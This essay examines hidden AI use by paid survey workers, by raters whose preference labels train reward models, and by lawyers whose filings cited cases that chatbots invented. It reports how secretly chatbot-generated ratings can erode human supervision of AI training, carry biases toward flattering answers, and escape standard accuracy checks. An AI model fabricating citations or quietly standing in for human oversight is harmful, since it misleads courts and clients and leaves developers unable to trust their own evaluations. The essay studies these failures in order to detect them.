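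In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model when asked to summarise a text. Chatbots are particularly suited to that task, so the estimate was a poor guide to online work in general. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a more typical survey in summer 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted answers. They suspected it in under 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They had only about 50 people in each group and couldn't confirm their suspicions, but a difference that large can't be due to chance. All the participants had approval ratings above 98%, so good ratings from previous customers did not identify honest workers.

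The best measurement so far uses chat histories instead of AI detection. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched the histories to 712,930 survey submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a survey at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. The true share of AI-assisted submissions may be higher, since three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month.

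Sehgal and colleagues also asked 2,500 Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help with a study. About 11% said yes when asked directly, and a list experiment, which hides individual answers, gave an estimate of 14%. But 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of these weekly users had used it on a study, as in the other sample, the true share would be at least 43%. The list experiment can't correct for forgetting, and the observed workers had completed about 1,750 submissions each, so many might have forgotten using a chatbot once or twice.

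Customers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as for the rest. Of the assisted submissions where the instructions had visibly banned AI, 60 had a payment decision, and customers paid for all of them. In more than half of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT had helped with questions about the worker's own attitudes, preferences or evaluations. About half involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Prolific's AI detector does not check such answers, and a rating of 5 out of 7 has no style to analyse and can't carry a watermark.

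However, 21 of the 408 workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each. A test that caught 20% of assisted submissions and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would produce an average of about 47 flags for each of those 21 workers and about three for each of the rest. Banning people after a single flag would punish many honest workers, but counting flags over hundreds of tasks would identify most of the heavy users. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence across studies in this way, which only the platform can do.

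Estimates of how many participants are fully automated vary more widely. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. But careless people might also fail these tests. Sehgal and colleagues cite another study that found agents made up at most 1% of participants on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that two of that study's authors work for Prolific.

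A worker wrongly flagged for using AI can lose a small payment and possibly access to the platform. If an AI-written answer is wrongly cleared, it ends up in data about people. Researchers seldom question anyone afterwards, because an interview would cost far more than the answer did. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 100 of whom had paid online workers for written answers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use. More than half of the 44 had excluded the suspect answers, but 14% had kept them in the data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey.

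### When the raters are training a model

Companies also pay people to judge AI systems. In a common method, a rater sees two answers from a chatbot and chooses the better one. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

If a rater pastes both answers into another chatbot and copies its verdict, the reward model learns that chatbot's preferences. Another model is then doing part of the supervision that the company believes people are doing. The two models may share weaknesses, such as a bias toward confident or flattering answers. Suppose people detect 60% of a certain kind of bad answer and a chatbot detects 20%. If 30% of ratings secretly come from the chatbot, the share detected falls to 48%, and the company will not know why. If the company judges raters by how often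 they agree with one another, it may even rank the cheats as the most reliable, because people who consult the same chatbot will agree more often.

This has already happened in commercial projects. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors hired to help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. They were supposed to assess chatbot responses themselves, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*. According to Futurism, documents from the data company Scale AI describe a flood of "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024 in a project to train Google's AI. The project was meant to employ experts, but the spam included GPT-generated reasoning, and Scale AI often paid for it anyway. None of these reports gives the share of ratings affected. Prolific's 1% may be a poor guide to that share, since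 rating chatbot answers is a different job with different pay.

AI help can distort annotation results even when it is offered openly. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave some of their 410 annotators suggestions from a language model on questions with more than one reasonable answer. The annotators largely accepted them. Language models then scored higher when tested against the resulting labels, though the models themselves had not improved. A company whose raters secretly use AI could overestimate its models in the same way, without knowing that any of its labels came from AI.

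Ordinary quality checks may not reveal the damage. In the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), corrupting between a sixth and a third of the preference labels halved the strength of the reward model's signal but hardly changed its accuracy on the standard test. Labels copied from a chatbot would contain different errors from Wu's, so those proportions may not carry over.

Questioning raters afterwards is unlikely to help much either. Wu secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. If honest raters often can't recognise their own choices, a rater's failure to explain a choice is poor evidence of cheating. A company that needs human judgement would do better to have at least some raters work under supervision, as universities do with secure assessment. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes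 scoring workers on what their answers add beyond what a language model could have supplied.

### Lawyers who sign for accuracy

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer's signature on a brief certifies that the lawyer has made reasonable inquiries and believes that the arguments have a basis in law and fact. It has never meant that the lawyer wrote the brief, and junior colleagues often draft documents for senior ones.

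In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and cited six decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed the brief without checking them. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, but wrote that there was nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. His complaint would have been the same if a trainee had invented the cases.

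A few weeks before that ruling, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of their filings or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against traditional legal sources. The first option is a claim about origin, which the court could hardly verify and did not need. The second mostly repeats lawyers' existing duty under Rule 11, though a reminder of the consequences might make some of them more careful. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a similar certificate in 2023 and dropped it the following year.

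In 2025, the High Court in London dealt with an unusual case of ghostwriting, in which a client did legal research for his own solicitor. The client in *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* had done the research partly with AI, and the solicitor relied on it. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The court referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator because he was responsible for checking the citations, whoever had found them.

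An invented citation is much easier to prove than AI authorship. A check may wrongly flag a genuine but obscure decision because a database lacks it, but the lawyer can correct the error by producing a copy. When ICLR checked the references in submitted papers, its software also wrongly flagged some real works, such as those whose titles the authors had translated into English, so at least three people looked at each paper with flagged references. ICLR then rejected the papers in which they confirmed invented references, and it offered an appeal.

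Missing an invented case can do serious harm. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce ruling that relied on two fictitious decisions. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the ruling, and the trial judge had signed it. A lawyer who skips checking saves time but may harm clients on either side. But opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look up the citations, unlike an author who receives a favourable AI review. The judge can also order the lawyer who filed the citations to explain them, and can impose further penalties for a dishonest answer.

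Courts care about authorship when they want a person's own evidence. The Supreme Court of New South Wales began enforcing rules in February 2025 that allow lawyers to use AI in written arguments if they verify the citations. The rules prohibit using AI to generate the content of affidavits and witness statements, because these should contain what the witness knows. A witness who signs a fluent account written by AI may believe every sentence, including details they do not remember.

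Expert evidence must meet both requirements, because the court wants an accurate report and the expert's independent opinion. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and expert on AI and misinformation, because it cited articles that GPT-4o had invented. Hancock said he stood by the substance of the declaration. If the citations had been real, the other side could still have cross-examined him about the opinion. This would have tested whether he understood and believed it, but not whether a chatbot had suggested it.
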